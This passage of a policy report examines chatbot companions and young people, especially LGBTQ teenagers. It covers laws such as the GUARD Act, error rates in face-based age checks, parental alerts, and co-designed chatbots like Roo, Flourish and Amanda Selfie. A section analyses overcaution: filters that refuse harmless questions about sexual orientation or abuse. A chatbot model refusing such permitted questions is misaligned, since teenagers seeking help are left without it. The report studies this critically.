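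The amendment addresses much of this objection. EFF accepts that the bill has improved but argues that a customer-service chatbot could still count as a companion if it sympathized with a complaint. This overlooks the requirement that a companion simulate a relationship or emotional interaction. EFF's concern about the fines is more convincing, because a small developer facing up to $250,000 per violation may well find it cheaper to block all young users than to ask a lawyer which conversations are allowed.

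EFF also gives the example of an isolated teenager who, with a parent's approval, practices social interaction with a chatbot. The GUARD Act would end this if the chatbot counted as a companion. It is unknown whether such practice improves real conversations, so how much the teenager would lose is less clear.

Technology companies have a direct interest in narrow definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies are trying to shape the rules to exempt some of their key products. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed AB 1064 because it covered general-purpose AI. The coalition pointed out that advice about healthy eating could help most teenagers but encourage one with an eating disorder, and that a chatbot cannot know about the disorder unless the user mentions it. This is a real problem,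 similar to that of giving safe advice about coming out. But exempting general-purpose chatbots would not solve it, and would leave the products most young people use outside the law.

R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* criticizes the bill, as it stood before the amendment, mainly for the benefits that young people would lose. It cites Pew data in which more teenagers say that chatbots affect their lives positively than negatively. The data include uses such as homework and entertainment, so they are weak evidence of how a romantic companion affects a lonely teenager. R Street also calls the bill unconstitutional. No court has considered the bill, and in the Garcia case a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

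*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) makes ITIF's case that bans repeat the mistakes of social media policy by cutting children off from benefits instead of targeting risks. Ambrose recommends parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. She also advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", which is hard to accept for companions because young people complain that chatbots take their side too readily.

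Both think tanks would leave most decisions to parents. This suits a teenager with caring, well-informed parents, who may know better than lawmakers whether a companion is helping. It could be worse than a ban for a gay teenager whose parents reject gay people, because they could take away his chatbot while his classmates kept theirs. In the Trevor Project's survey, a third of respondents said they went without mental health care partly because they didn't want to ask a parent for permission.

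### How many would lose their only support

The OxWell survey offers a starting point for estimating how many young people rely on a chatbot alone. Of the 662 English pupils who had used AI for mental health support, 52 (7.9%) had used no other source. Those 52 were 0.2% of all 24,132 pupils.

The true figure could be several times higher, because OxWell found far fewer users than other surveys and missed young people not in school. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 25% of teenagers had used a chatbot for mental health support. If 7.9% of those users had no other source of support, they would make up 2% of all teenagers, or 20 in the same school. This estimate is probably too high, because the teenagers OxWell's stricter question missed may be casual users with other people to talk to.

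Some young people who rely on a chatbot alone would also keep it under a ban. OxWell's examples were ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and all three would remain available if a ban covered only apps designed as companions. If American teenagers resemble these pupils, Character.AI's removal of minors would have left most of the 52 unaffected. Under New York's law, they would still have a chatbot, but it would not retain what they had told it about their troubles from one day to the next. Under the GUARD Act, they could lose their support if a court, or a cautious company, decided that discussing a teenager's problems made ChatGPT a companion.

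Young people whose only source of support is AI do not necessarily find it helpful. Only 56% of the OxWell users who rated AI called it helpful. If the same share of the 52 with no other support felt that way, a ban would take away something that about 29 of them valued. Some might then turn to a teacher or a helpline, but the OxWell survey had no question about what they would do without AI.

The count also leaves out young people who have other support but cannot use it for a particular problem. The boy who asked ChatGPT about being bisexual and Muslim may have had a teacher to talk to about exams. If so, he would not have been one of the 52, but a ban could still have taken away the only place he felt able to ask.

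## Age checks, content filters and parental alerts

Laws that treat minors differently require companies to work out which users are minors. Companies also filter what teenagers can do with a chatbot, and OpenAI alerts some parents when a teenager seems to be in danger. All three safeguards make mistakes. Official tests have found that face-based age checks make more mistakes for some groups than for others. The main worries about the other two are that filters could block harmless questions about being gay and that alerts could expose teenagers to hostile parents. These are predictions based on older systems and on how the current ones work.

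### Three ways to check someone's age

Age assurance is any check on a user's age. The most exact method uses an identity document. The user photographs a passport or driver's license, software reads the date of birth, and a selfie can confirm that the document is theirs. This method is rarely wrong, but it shuts out adults who have no suitable document or do not want to show one.

Face estimation requires only a selfie. A model trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates the person's age, and the company compares that estimate with a threshold. The software doesn't need to identify the person and can delete the photograph immediately.

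A company can also predict age from behavior. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes the system that ChatGPT began using in January 2026, which considers how long an account has existed, when and how the user is active, and what age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may look at the general topics of the user's conversations. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT switches to a version for teenagers. An adult can reverse this by verifying their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

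This system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in 2026 that the system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version and resented having to provide more personal details to get out. OpenAI had said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would apply teen settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age, which protects more minors but also misclassifies more adults.

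Behavioral age prediction could work less well for people with unusual account histories. If a 19-year-old opens a new account because an abusive ex-boyfriend knows her old password, the system has little activity from which to estimate her age. *Part E* of the Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial examines similar methods for people with few identity documents or little digital history. OpenAI's 12% figure covers minors who passed as adults, so it can't show whether prediction works less well for adults like her.

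### Errors by sex and region of birth

Age estimates based on faces are often a few years off, so a company that wants to keep out 17-year-olds has to set its threshold above 18. Under a policy called Challenge 25, anyone who looks 25 or older gets in, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it a false positive when an algorithm overestimates a minor's age and lets them through, and a false negative when it places an adult below the threshold.

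*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's continuing tests of age-estimation algorithms on photographs from several official sources, including American immigration offices. An August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms, 30 of which passed girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older more often than boys of the same age. The table gives results for one of the most accurate algorithms, made by the company Regula. The table's last column is 100% minus the published share of 18-year-olds who passed.

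| Sex and region of birth | 17-year-olds who passed as 25 or older | 18-year-olds who had to give more proof |
|---|---|---|
| Female, West Africa | 9% | 86% |
| Male, West Africa | 3% | 94% |
| Female, South Asia | 3% | 97% |
| Male, South Asia | 0.7% | 99% |
| Female, Eastern Europe | 2% | 97% |
| Male, Eastern Europe | 0% | 99.8% |

A 17-year-old girl born in West Africa is more likely than the others to get the adult version of a chatbot, and lose whatever protection the teen version offers, because face checks tend to overestimate her age. Once she turns 18, that tendency works slightly in her favor. These results show that minors are protected unequally, but they don't support the simple claim that face checks shut out more people from ethnic minorities.

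The differences between groups depend heavily on the algorithm. An early algorithm from the company Neurotechnology passed 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa as 25 or older, compared with 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Its next algorithm passed only 10% of the West African group, but 37% of boys born in East Asia. A company choosing an age check can avoid some of the worst disparities by consulting such figures, and a regulator could require it to do so.

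Age checks challenge young adults much more often than NIST's average for all adults suggests. Regula's algorithm sent 12.6% of adults aged 18 to 71 for further proof, with each year of age counted equally. Ages 18 to 24 make up 13% of that range, so the result is about what one would expect if the algorithm challenged everyone under 25 and nobody older. On average across the groups, it challenged 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds. These are the ages at which Americans most often ask chatbots for mental health advice.

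Lowering the threshold would help young adults but let more minors through. With a threshold of 22 instead of 25, Regula's algorithm challenged 6.9% of adults and passed 2.1% of minors (an average weighted toward older teenagers). With a threshold of 28, it challenged 19% of adults and passed 0.1% of minors.

### Skin tone and newer results

NIST does not measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity and point out that algorithms may also respond to features such as the shape of the jaw or eyebrows. The groups in the table would not include a Black teenager born in Chicago.

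Australia's age assurance trial examined skin tone, but accounts of its results conflict. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* quotes the final report as finding "no significant evidence" of systemic disparity between skin tone groups. The Guardian's analysis of the trial's data found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or Southeast Asian background. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification estimation*, the trial also reported more false positives among people with darker skin. The accounts may conflict partly because some results are grouped by skin tone and others by background, and people of different backgrounds can have the same skin tone.

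The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025), which covers age estimation, acknowledges that some systems were less accurate for non-White users and for women and girls near an age threshold, and that training data contain too few Indigenous people. Better data could reduce these errors, and vendors said during the trial that they were working on it.

A chatbot that admits users from age 13 would wrongly turn away many younger teenagers if it relied on their faces alone to check age. In the Australian trial, facial age checks set at 13 rejected 22% of 13-year-olds and 6% of 15-year-olds.

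Newer algorithms have smaller gaps, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers NIST's results for May 2026. One new algorithm, from Entrust, had false negative rates of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males. Men were therefore about twice as likely as women to be wrongly asked for more proof, which fits the earlier finding that most algorithms mistake girls for adults more often than they do boys.

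### Who gets shut out

Adults whom an age check mistakes for minors lose access only if they can't or won't prove their age another way. The share of adults wrongly shut out is therefore the share misjudged multiplied by the share of that group who can't or won't provide proof.

Suppose an age check wrongly classifies 10% of the adults in one group as minors, and 5% of those misclassified cannot or will not show other proof of age. The check then shuts out 0.5% of the group's adults. If both figures are 20% in a second group, it shuts out 4%. Adults in the second group are eight times as likely to lose access, although the check's error rate for them is only twice as high.

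For the youngest adults, being able and willing to prove their age matters far more than the accuracy of the face check. Suppose a Challenge 25 policy, which asks anyone who looks under 25 for further proof of age, sends 96% of 18-year-olds for that proof. It would shut out 4.8% of 18-year-olds in a group where 5% lack proof or refuse to give it, and 19.2% in a group where 20% do. Making the face check equally accurate for both groups would barely change these figures, while accepting more kinds of proof would help much more.

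Multiplying the share of a group that the check misjudges by the share that lacks proof of age can also understate how many people are shut out, because some people may be both harder to judge and less able to prove their age. For example, a trans man may look younger than he is and no longer resemble his passport photo. If the check misjudges 20% of a group and 20% of the group lacks usable proof, multiplying gives 4%. But if 40% of those misjudged lack proof, the check shuts out 8% of the group.

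EFF argues that trans and gender-nonconforming people, undocumented immigrants and abuse survivors tend to avoid systems that make them reveal who they are. If so, they would be less willing than others to prove their age and more likely to lose access. A survivor may fear that a leak could help her abuser find her, and an undocumented student may not want a record that authorities could obtain. EFF also notes that the GUARD Act originally had no appeal process for errors in age estimation and required companies to check ages repeatedly, which would mean storing sensitive data or asking for it again.

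The argument is plausible, but EFF does not estimate how many people in these groups would refuse. Persona commonly accepts passports, so some undocumented people could pass if they were willing to show a foreign one. Persona requires the user's full name and, when it checks an ID, compares the photo with the selfie. A trans woman whose passport shows her old name and appearance might fail the comparison, or might prefer the teen version to showing a company her passport.

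Shekarchi and colleagues report that facial systems trained on two genders systematically misclassify transgender and nonbinary people. This does not settle how well age checks work for trans people, because software that classifies a trans man as a woman may still estimate his age correctly. NIST's photographs come with records of age, and in some cases sex and country of birth, but not of whether the person is transgender.

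A check can establish age without recording identity, which is the best reply to EFF's claim that a system "must determine and record who you are" to verify age. Face estimation needs only a photograph. Most vendors in the Australian trial kept no biometric data, and two could process faces on the user's own device. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* also describes reusable tokens, which let someone prove their age once and show the result elsewhere. A chatbot company could then learn that a user is over 18 without seeing the user's face or name.

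Such checks reduce the privacy risk less for users near the age threshold, because face estimates work best for people well above it. According to the Australian trial, errors near the limit are inevitable and companies need other methods to correct them. A 40-year-old will usually pass with a selfie, while an 18-year-old will often still have to provide a document. Users also have to trust the company to delete the image, and those with good reason to fear exposure may not.

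Two think tanks make broader objections. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* warns that universal checks would create a national identity database of chatbot users. That could happen if companies stored identity documents, but not if they received only a yes or no about each user's age. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that more accurate checks take away more of users' privacy and that young people can easily get around many of them. Checks may let in a teenager who uses an older brother's face or ID and still shut out an 18-year-old who follows the rules but has no passport.

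The harm also depends on what happens after a failed check. If ChatGPT misclassifies an adult as a minor, they can keep using it with teen protections. Under the GUARD Act, an adult who could not prove their age would lose access to their companion entirely, so the same error rate would do much more damage.

### When a filter blocks a harmless question

A content filter typically examines the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply and scores how likely they are to contain something forbidden. If the score is too high, the chatbot refuses, changes the subject or leaves out part of the answer. A strict setting stops more harmful material but also blocks more harmless material by mistake, which is called over-blocking.

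Content filters are especially likely to block questions about sexuality, self-harm and abuse by mistake, because these questions share words with the material the filters are meant to stop. A 14-year-old who asks whether it is normal to like other girls may use terms that also appear in pornography. A boy who describes being sexually abused by his stepfather is asking for help, but his message describes a sexual act with a child. If the chatbot refuses to discuss it, he may conclude that he said something wrong.

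A filter can apply the same rule to everyone and still affect some groups more. Suppose it blocks 10% of harmless messages that mention sexual orientation and 1% of all other harmless messages. A gay teenager who mentions orientation in 30 of 100 harmless messages would have about 3.7 blocked, compared with about 1.5 for a straight classmate who mentions it in five.

ChatGPT's teen version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI does not list sexual orientation or gender identity among the restricted topics, so ChatGPT should still answer questions about being gay. The limit on romantic role-play would take away the chance to rehearse asking someone out from straight and gay boys alike, but it could matter more to a gay boy, who may have nobody else to practice with.

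Shekarchi and colleagues cite research in which older automated moderation systems disproportionately flagged, restricted or removed harmless LGBTQ content on online platforms. The systems had learned mainly from the majority's posts and classified other forms of expression as abnormal. These findings give some reason for concern, but they can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot refuses a gay teenager's question, since a language model can use more context than a filter that reacts to particular words.

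Even successive versions of a chatbot can behave differently. In one study in the same review, researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 the same question about a possible HIV infection on behalf of people with 14 different identities. The newer model was more likely to acknowledge stigma against lesbian, gay and transgender users and to suggest services that would welcome them. Neither model is a good guide to how the teen version of ChatGPT behaves in late 2026.

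Filters can also protect LGBTQ young people. Shekarchi and colleagues describe a survey of 571 LGBT adolescents in which online activism brought more social support but also more exposure to homophobic and transphobic material. That exposure accounted for the link between activism and symptoms of depression and anxiety, and the researchers wanted platforms to use AI to remove such material. In another study, 173 young people shared their private Instagram messages. The LGBTQ participants had faced more severe risks in these messages, including sexual and self-harm content, but young people also found support for their sexual identity there. A filter that blocked all discussion of sexuality would have removed much of that support along with the harmful content.

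Designers can reduce over-blocking by filtering requests according to what the user wants the chatbot to do, not by topic. A request for explicit role-play and a question about coming out both concern sexuality, but the chatbot should refuse only the first. To find remaining errors, testers could ask the teen version the same questions as a boy and as a girl, such as how to tell a parent about a boyfriend, and compare how often it refuses. They would also need to judge whether each reply was useful, because counting refusals alone would miss vague answers.

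When a teenager's ChatGPT account is linked to a parent's, only the parent can switch off the "Reduce sensitive content" setting. A supportive parent could do so if it kept blocking their son's questions, but a boy who has not told his parents why he wants it off would find it harder to ask.

### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) points out that the reporting rules for human therapists did not apply to ChatGPT. The controls include alerts that let the company warn a family, but only if the parent and teenager have agreed to connect their accounts.

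OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either a parent or a teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other has to accept. Suppose a 15-year-old with a linked account writes that he wants to die. OpenAI's systems flag the conversation, and a specially trained person reviews it. If the reviewer finds a serious risk of self-harm, OpenAI can notify the parent by email, text message or phone alert. The notice briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest where to find help, but it does not include the conversation. The parent also cannot read the boy's chat history through the controls.

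Reviewers can also alert parents to signs of disordered eating. Since July 2026, OpenAI may notify parents if it closes a teenager's account over violent activity. The company says this should not happen because of fiction, games or general anger. Its review process for closed accounts may differ from the one for self-harm.

Human review should catch some false alarms, such as song lyrics or a scene from a story. OpenAI still expects to alert some parents when there is no real danger, and considers that better than staying silent. It also warns that the system will miss some teenagers in danger. More reviewers would not help teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's, including those estranged from their families. LGBTQ young people may be less likely to link accounts, since they more often hide their AI use.

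An alert is useful only if someone can respond to it. A parent may have no training and no way to get a therapy appointment that week.

### Supportive and hostile homes

In a supportive home, the alert could save the 15-year-old's life. His mother can sit with him, remove dangerous items from the house and take him to a doctor, none of which a chatbot can do. He may have told ChatGPT what he could not bring himself to tell her, as did the 16-year-old in the letter New York's governor read. If ChatGPT then kept his secret, the person best able to protect him would not know he was in danger.

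Suppose instead that the boy is gay and his father has threatened to throw out any gay son. OpenAI's notice would not mention his orientation, an important protection against outing him. But his father will probably ask what is wrong, and may demand the phone and read the conversation. If the boy wants to die because his father beats him, the notice would go to his abuser.

The boy can unlink his account at any time, but ChatGPT then tells his father. A worried parent needs to know that alerts have stopped, but in a controlling home the notification could provoke the confrontation the boy was trying to avoid. The effects of other controls also depend on the home. Quiet hours can help a teenager sleep, but a hostile parent could use them to block ChatGPT during the only hours when the teenager has some privacy.

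A policy that helps most families can still harm a particular group. In a hypothetical example, a parental alert lowers the risk of serious harm by two percentage points in a supportive home and raises it by five points in a hostile one. If 100 of 1,000 teenagers live in hostile homes, alerts would prevent 18 cases of serious harm and cause five. If 400 do, alerts would prevent 12 cases and cause 20. Alerts would cause more cases than they prevent if more than about 29% of the teenagers lived in hostile homes.

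The real effects of parental alerts could be very different. A parent who dislikes having a gay child may still rush him to a hospital, and without an alert the child may die. A suicide warning would not lead to violence in every home where nobody respects a trans teenager's pronouns. To measure the effects, researchers would have to ask teenagers and their parents separately what happened after an alert.

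OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult choose one person whom ChatGPT may notify about a serious risk of suicide. A teenager can invite only a parent or guardian. Letting teenagers also name an aunt, an older sister or a school counselor could make alerts safer, because a reviewer who saw signs of abuse at home could contact that person first. LGBTQ teenagers who helped design a text-message support tool also worked on procedures to avoid outing young people to their parents.

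If a teenager is in immediate danger and a trusted relative does not answer the phone, someone else needs to be alerted. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was at risk and it could not reach a parent. Contacting them could save someone whose parents are absent or dangerous. But young people who already avoid care because they fear the police or an involuntary hospital stay could become less willing to disclose that they are in danger. Telling teenagers in advance who might receive an alert, and what it would contain, would let them judge that risk before they confide in the chatbot.

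## What happens when young people help design the chatbot

In co-design, intended users help decide what a product does. For example, before a company builds an alert, it could ask teenagers whom the alert should notify. LGBTQ teenagers in co-design projects have found faults that developers missed, and the developers have fixed many of them. But nobody has shown that co-designed chatbots help young people more than ordinary ones do. One co-designed chatbot in Brazil, with the persona of a Black transgender woman, attracted a larger share of White and highly educated users than human outreach workers did.

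Young people have mostly helped design tools that provide health information or structured support, not commercial companions. These tools are therefore only indirect evidence of how teenagers would redesign Character.AI or Replika.

### How co-design works

A project usually starts with a prototype or an existing chatbot. Researchers recruit people like its intended users, have them try it, and collect their criticisms. The developers decide which criticisms to act on and build a new version. In a thorough project, researchers then test that version on people who had no part in designing it and check whether some groups benefit more than others.

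Who is recruited affects which faults are found. As in surveys, requiring a parent's consent can exclude teenagers who are hiding their identity at home. *Strategies to develop an LGBTQIA+-inclusive adolescent sexual health program evaluation* makes this argument and warns that asking parents for consent could also out participants. Its evaluators obtained a waiver of parental consent for those aged 14 to 17.

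The questions researchers ask also affect what they learn from young people. Shekarchi and colleagues describe a project on preventing eating disorders in which 15 adolescents, most of them from sexual minorities, discussed a chatbot's inclusiveness only when researchers raised it.

Young people can influence only the decisions that developers have not already made. Will Liem told Groos that many of the LGBTQ teenagers on his council turned against his plan for an AI tool during 2025, but a team already committed to building a chatbot can hardly act on that objection. Young people have more influence when they join early. *Recentring young people in AI for mental health support* describes a group of 15- to 17-year-olds who advised on a mental health chatbot from the earliest phase. Because of them, the developers made the chatbot gender-neutral and added drugs, alcohol and sexuality to its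 topics. The article calls such examples rare.

### Roo

Planned Parenthood's chatbot Roo is free on the organization's website and handled about 640,000 sessions in 2023. It matches keywords in a question to an answer that staff wrote in advance. This makes it less likely than ChatGPT to make up facts, but it cannot answer questions that staff did not anticipate.

For *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot*, Liem, Casline and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 teenagers, aged 15 to 18, through social media advertisements and a research registry in 2023, without requiring parental consent. The teenagers tried Roo on their own and then discussed it for a week on a private Discord server, where they could use pseudonyms. The researchers posted three open-ended questions and treated emoji reactions as a sign of agreement.

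The teenagers found that Roo often had no answer to moderately detailed questions and offered too little for transgender users. They also disliked vague answers. One wanted statistics and would rather have had no answer than be told that everybody is different. Another warned that mentioning a typical age for first sex could pressure someone to have sex by 17. Both concerns are reasonable, so Roo has to give figures and explain that nobody needs to match them.

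Planned Parenthood added 15 answers on testosterone, chest binding and getting health care as a transgender person. It also added material on sexual assault, miscarriage and sex toys, and made it clearer that Roo is an AI tool. A suggested question about whether sex hurts the first time "for girls" now refers to "people with vaginas". One teenager pointed out that a young girl would probably still use the old wording, and that Roo had to recognize it. Planned Parenthood left a topic menu, a dark mode and a more capable language model for possible later versions.

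The teenagers may not have raised all of these criticisms unprompted, because one of the researchers' questions named sexual assault, miscarriage and sex toys as topics that Roo might cover better. The teenagers did not reject AI altogether, but several wanted a way to reach a human. The public version of Roo already had one, but the researchers had removed it from the study version.

The group included six cisgender boys and nine transgender, gender-nonconforming or questioning teenagers, but no cisgender girls. A cisgender lesbian or bisexual girl might have noticed other gaps. Only one participant was Black. Planned Parenthood chose changes partly by how many teenagers raised or endorsed them. This is sensible for common problems but could neglect a serious one that affected only that participant. Liem and colleagues did not test whether other teenagers found the revised Roo more useful.

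### Flourish

Flourish is a text-message program for adolescents who have been bullied or harassed online. (De Freitas and colleagues audited a different product with the same name, a wellness companion.) Its developers at the University of Pittsburgh worked with 33 LGBTQ young people aged 13 to 18 who had experienced online victimization and, at some point, suicidal thoughts or behavior. Eleven parents and ten professionals also took part.

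Shekarchi and colleagues asked 20 young people how much of the program a machine should run, and 19 chose full or partial automation. Most of the 19 wanted a version that could hand over to a human when needed, as did several of the teenagers who tested Roo. A teenager may prefer an automated reply at midnight but still want a person when the situation gets worse.

The resulting prototype had a very high average score of 91 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question measure of how easy a product is to use. *A web based intervention to support the mental well being* (Lucassen, 2025) reports a score of 78.8, graded B+, for Oneself, a website for LGBTQ adolescents. *Digital health interventions for suicide prevention among LGBTQ* reports that all the young people who tested Flourish thought they could use it without a parent's help. But an easy-to-use program can still fail to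 reduce suicidal thoughts.

The developers took precautions at every stage of the study to avoid outing participants to their parents. A parental alert like ChatGPT's would be hard to reconcile with that aim, even if it didn't mention the teenager's orientation.

A randomized trial now under way involves parents more closely. The University of Pittsburgh's *Development and Testing of imHere4U* describes a plan to recruit 80 cyberbullied adolescents aged 12 to 17 who are at risk of suicide. Caregivers join a half-hour introductory session with a clinician and receive information about their child's crisis contacts. Because the trial recruits young people for cyberbullying or online discrimination, a gay teenager may be able to join without coming out to a parent. The list of contacts could still reveal it if it included, for example, the leader of an LGBTQ youth group.

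Half of the participants will use Flourish for four weeks, and the rest will receive only short questionnaires by text message. Researchers will follow both groups for about six months. The trial is mainly meant to test whether a larger study is feasible. It may also show whether Flourish does more than questionnaires, but it won't show whether co-design made Flourish better.

### Amanda Selfie

Amanda Selfie was a chatbot on Facebook Messenger that encouraged Brazilian adolescents to consider PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. It was part of a study of PrEP in three cities among boys who have sex with men and transgender girls and young women, all aged 15 to 19. *A Transgender Chatbot (Amanda Selfie) to Create Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Demand Among Adolescents* (Massa, Ferraz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team developed it over 21 months with adolescents from these groups.

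The team gave Amanda the persona of a young Black transgender woman because it expected stigmatized users to identify with her. A transgender woman and a group of adolescents rewrote health workers' answers using slang from Brazil's transgender community. Adolescents who saw the first drawings thought Amanda looked too sexualized, and some wanted her African features more prominent, so the team redrew her.

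At first, the chatbot opened with a playful quiz and then asked about HIV risk, and 50 of 122 adolescents left during these steps. The team dropped the quiz for adolescents, made the risk questions optional and let users continue the conversation with a person. The share who booked an appointment then rose from 17% (12 of 69) to 46% (26 of 57). The rise cannot be attributed to any single change because the team made several at once, and the two groups of users may also have differed.

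Peer educators (outreach workers from the same communities) were recruiting on social media at the same time. The table's last column gives PrEP starts as a share of the adolescents in the target group.

| Channel | People who made contact | Adolescents in the target group | Started PrEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda Selfie | 757 | 130 (17.2%) | 19 (14.6%) |
| Peer educators on Instagram | 332 | 286 (86.1%) | 59 (20.6%) |
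| Peer educators on Facebook or WhatsApp | 150 | 73 (48.7%) | 31 (42.5%) |

Amanda talked to more people than the peer educators, but far fewer of them belonged to the study's target group. Of those who did, a smaller share started PrEP. Across both of the peer educators' channels, 74.5% of contacts were with target adolescents, and 25.1% of these adolescents started PrEP. Shekarchi and colleagues reverse the comparison and credit Amanda with the higher figures.

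The study did not randomly assign adolescents to a channel, so the gap does not measure how persuasive a chatbot is compared with a person. Amanda had to wait for users to write, while peer educators could approach likely candidates. Peer educators could also agree on a convenient time or meet a nervous 16-year-old outside the clinic, which Amanda could not do. In *It was unusual but amazing*, participants in the same PrEP study described the peer educators as welcoming and relaxed.

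### Who used Amanda

The target adolescents who used Amanda differed sharply from those whom peer educators reached online. White adolescents made up 52.3% of Amanda's users but 17.3% of the peer educators' contacts, while Black adolescents made up 18.5% and 53.2%, respectively. A larger share of Amanda's users had attended university (35.4% compared with 25.9%), and a larger share were transgender women (15.4% compared with 5.0%). The persona may therefore have attracted transgender users without attracting Black users.

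Massa and colleagues conclude that better-educated transgender users in particular accepted the chatbot well, but these percentages measure who used it, not who liked it. For example, Black adolescents who never came across Amanda did not reject it. The inequality that the study documents is in reach. It does not report how many users of each skin color started PrEP, so Amanda may have worked equally well for everyone who found it.

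They suggest that adolescents with more money and better access to technology were more likely to find a new, little-known page that users had to contact first. The choice of platform probably also narrowed the chatbot's reach. The team picked Messenger partly because Brazilian phone plans often include free data for it, which should have helped poorer users, but many adolescents had already moved to other apps. Adolescents interviewed about the final version asked for Amanda to be on WhatsApp and Instagram, but the team did not have time to make the change.

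Geography is another possible explanation, because the published comparison does not adjust for city. One of the three cities was Salvador, where most people are Black or of mixed race. If peer educators were especially active online there, they would have reached more Black adolescents even if Amanda appealed equally to everyone.

### Disabled and ethnic-minority young people

Young people with ADHD in Britain have helped design SmartADHD, a chatbot for people aged 16 to 25. Bryant, Hallett and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People*, formed a group of nine people with ADHD and four parents to work on it. The group asked for plain language, short blocks of information and no words such as "deficit" outside clinical definitions. They also thought that streaks and reminders could keep people using the chatbot but might make them feel pressured and guilty.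 This warning could also be useful to companies that make AI companions, since some teenagers already feel guilty about leaving a chatbot.

The prototype ran on GPT-4o and used official British health guidance as its source material. Three young people with ADHD and three parents tried it. They generally liked its answers but could not tell where the information came from. They disagreed about the avatar, a dark-skinned woman in medical scrubs. Some thought it looked professional, others found it clinical or unsettling, and one suggested an animal instead. Several wanted to be able to customize the avatar or turn it off, which would suit the group better than another fixed persona.

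Five of the 13 group members were from ethnic minorities, but only four were known to be under 25. Only two people took part in the workshop on adapting the chatbot to underserved groups. Very few young people therefore helped design SmartADHD, and Bryant and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

The closest recent work with autistic people concerns adults. *Understanding the workplace needs of autistic adults in Singapore* describes workshops, co-led by an autistic researcher, on a chatbot for use at work. No published project appears to have involved deaf or physically disabled young people in designing a companion.

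Shekarchi and colleagues describe a summer course in which Black young people examined how AI perpetuates racial violence and proposed principles for designing it. McKay, Lamblin and colleagues tested Bud, a co-designed app for international students, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial With an Internal Pilot of a Co‐Designed App*. Students improved in the short term whether they used Bud or structured educational material, and Bud was not superior. Bud is not a chatbot, but the result is a reason not to assume that a co-designed product will work better than a simpler alternative.

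### How to test whether co-design helps

The volunteers in these projects are probably more comfortable with technology, and with discussing their identity, than many of the teenagers the tools are for. Researchers also tend to ask them about the product they have just helped improve, so their feedback may be too favorable. In a fair test, researchers would recruit other young people and randomly give them either a co-designed chatbot or an ordinary one.

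Shekarchi and colleagues found no study that had made this comparison. A team could make it by producing two new versions of one chatbot with the same language model and budget. Professional designers would develop one version on their own and the other with teenagers. Without equal budgets, the co-designed version might be better only because people had spent more time on it. Researchers would also need to repeat the exercise with several design groups, because one good result might come from 15 unusually perceptive teenagers.

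Suppose that, compared with the ordinary chatbot, three months of using the co-designed one lowers distress by 0.3 standard deviations among cisgender participants but only 0.1 among transgender participants. If the groups are the same size, the average benefit is 0.2. The difference between the groups' benefits is also 0.2, but it is much harder to detect.

With N participants split evenly between the two versions, the standard error of the average benefit (the typical size of its random error) is about 2/√N standard deviations. Each group's benefit is estimated from only half the participants, so it is less precise. The difference between the two groups' benefits combines the errors of both estimates, so its standard error is 4/√N, twice that of the average benefit.

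A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting the average benefit of 0.2 requires 784 participants, and detecting the difference of 0.2 between the groups requires four times as many, or 3,136. Half of them, 1,568, would have to be transgender, more than twice the number OxWell found among 24,132 pupils. If only 10% of participants were transgender, the total would rise to about 8,700. Researchers should recruit the groups in equal numbers instead of waiting for a general sample to include enough transgender people.

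Existing trials are far smaller. The trial of the Purrble robot, with 153 participants, found no significant difference in benefit between transgender and cisgender young people. By the same arithmetic, it could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, although adjusting for participants' starting scores would lower that threshold. The two groups could therefore have benefited equally or quite unequally. Flourish's trial of 80 participants will be even less likely to detect a difference.

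Researchers who compare many groups also risk finding differences that are not real. With ten independent comparisons and no true differences, they have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^10). Before the trial begins, they should name the few comparisons that matter most. Several teams could also use the same questionnaires and combine their data, which may be the only practical way to reach 3,000 participants.

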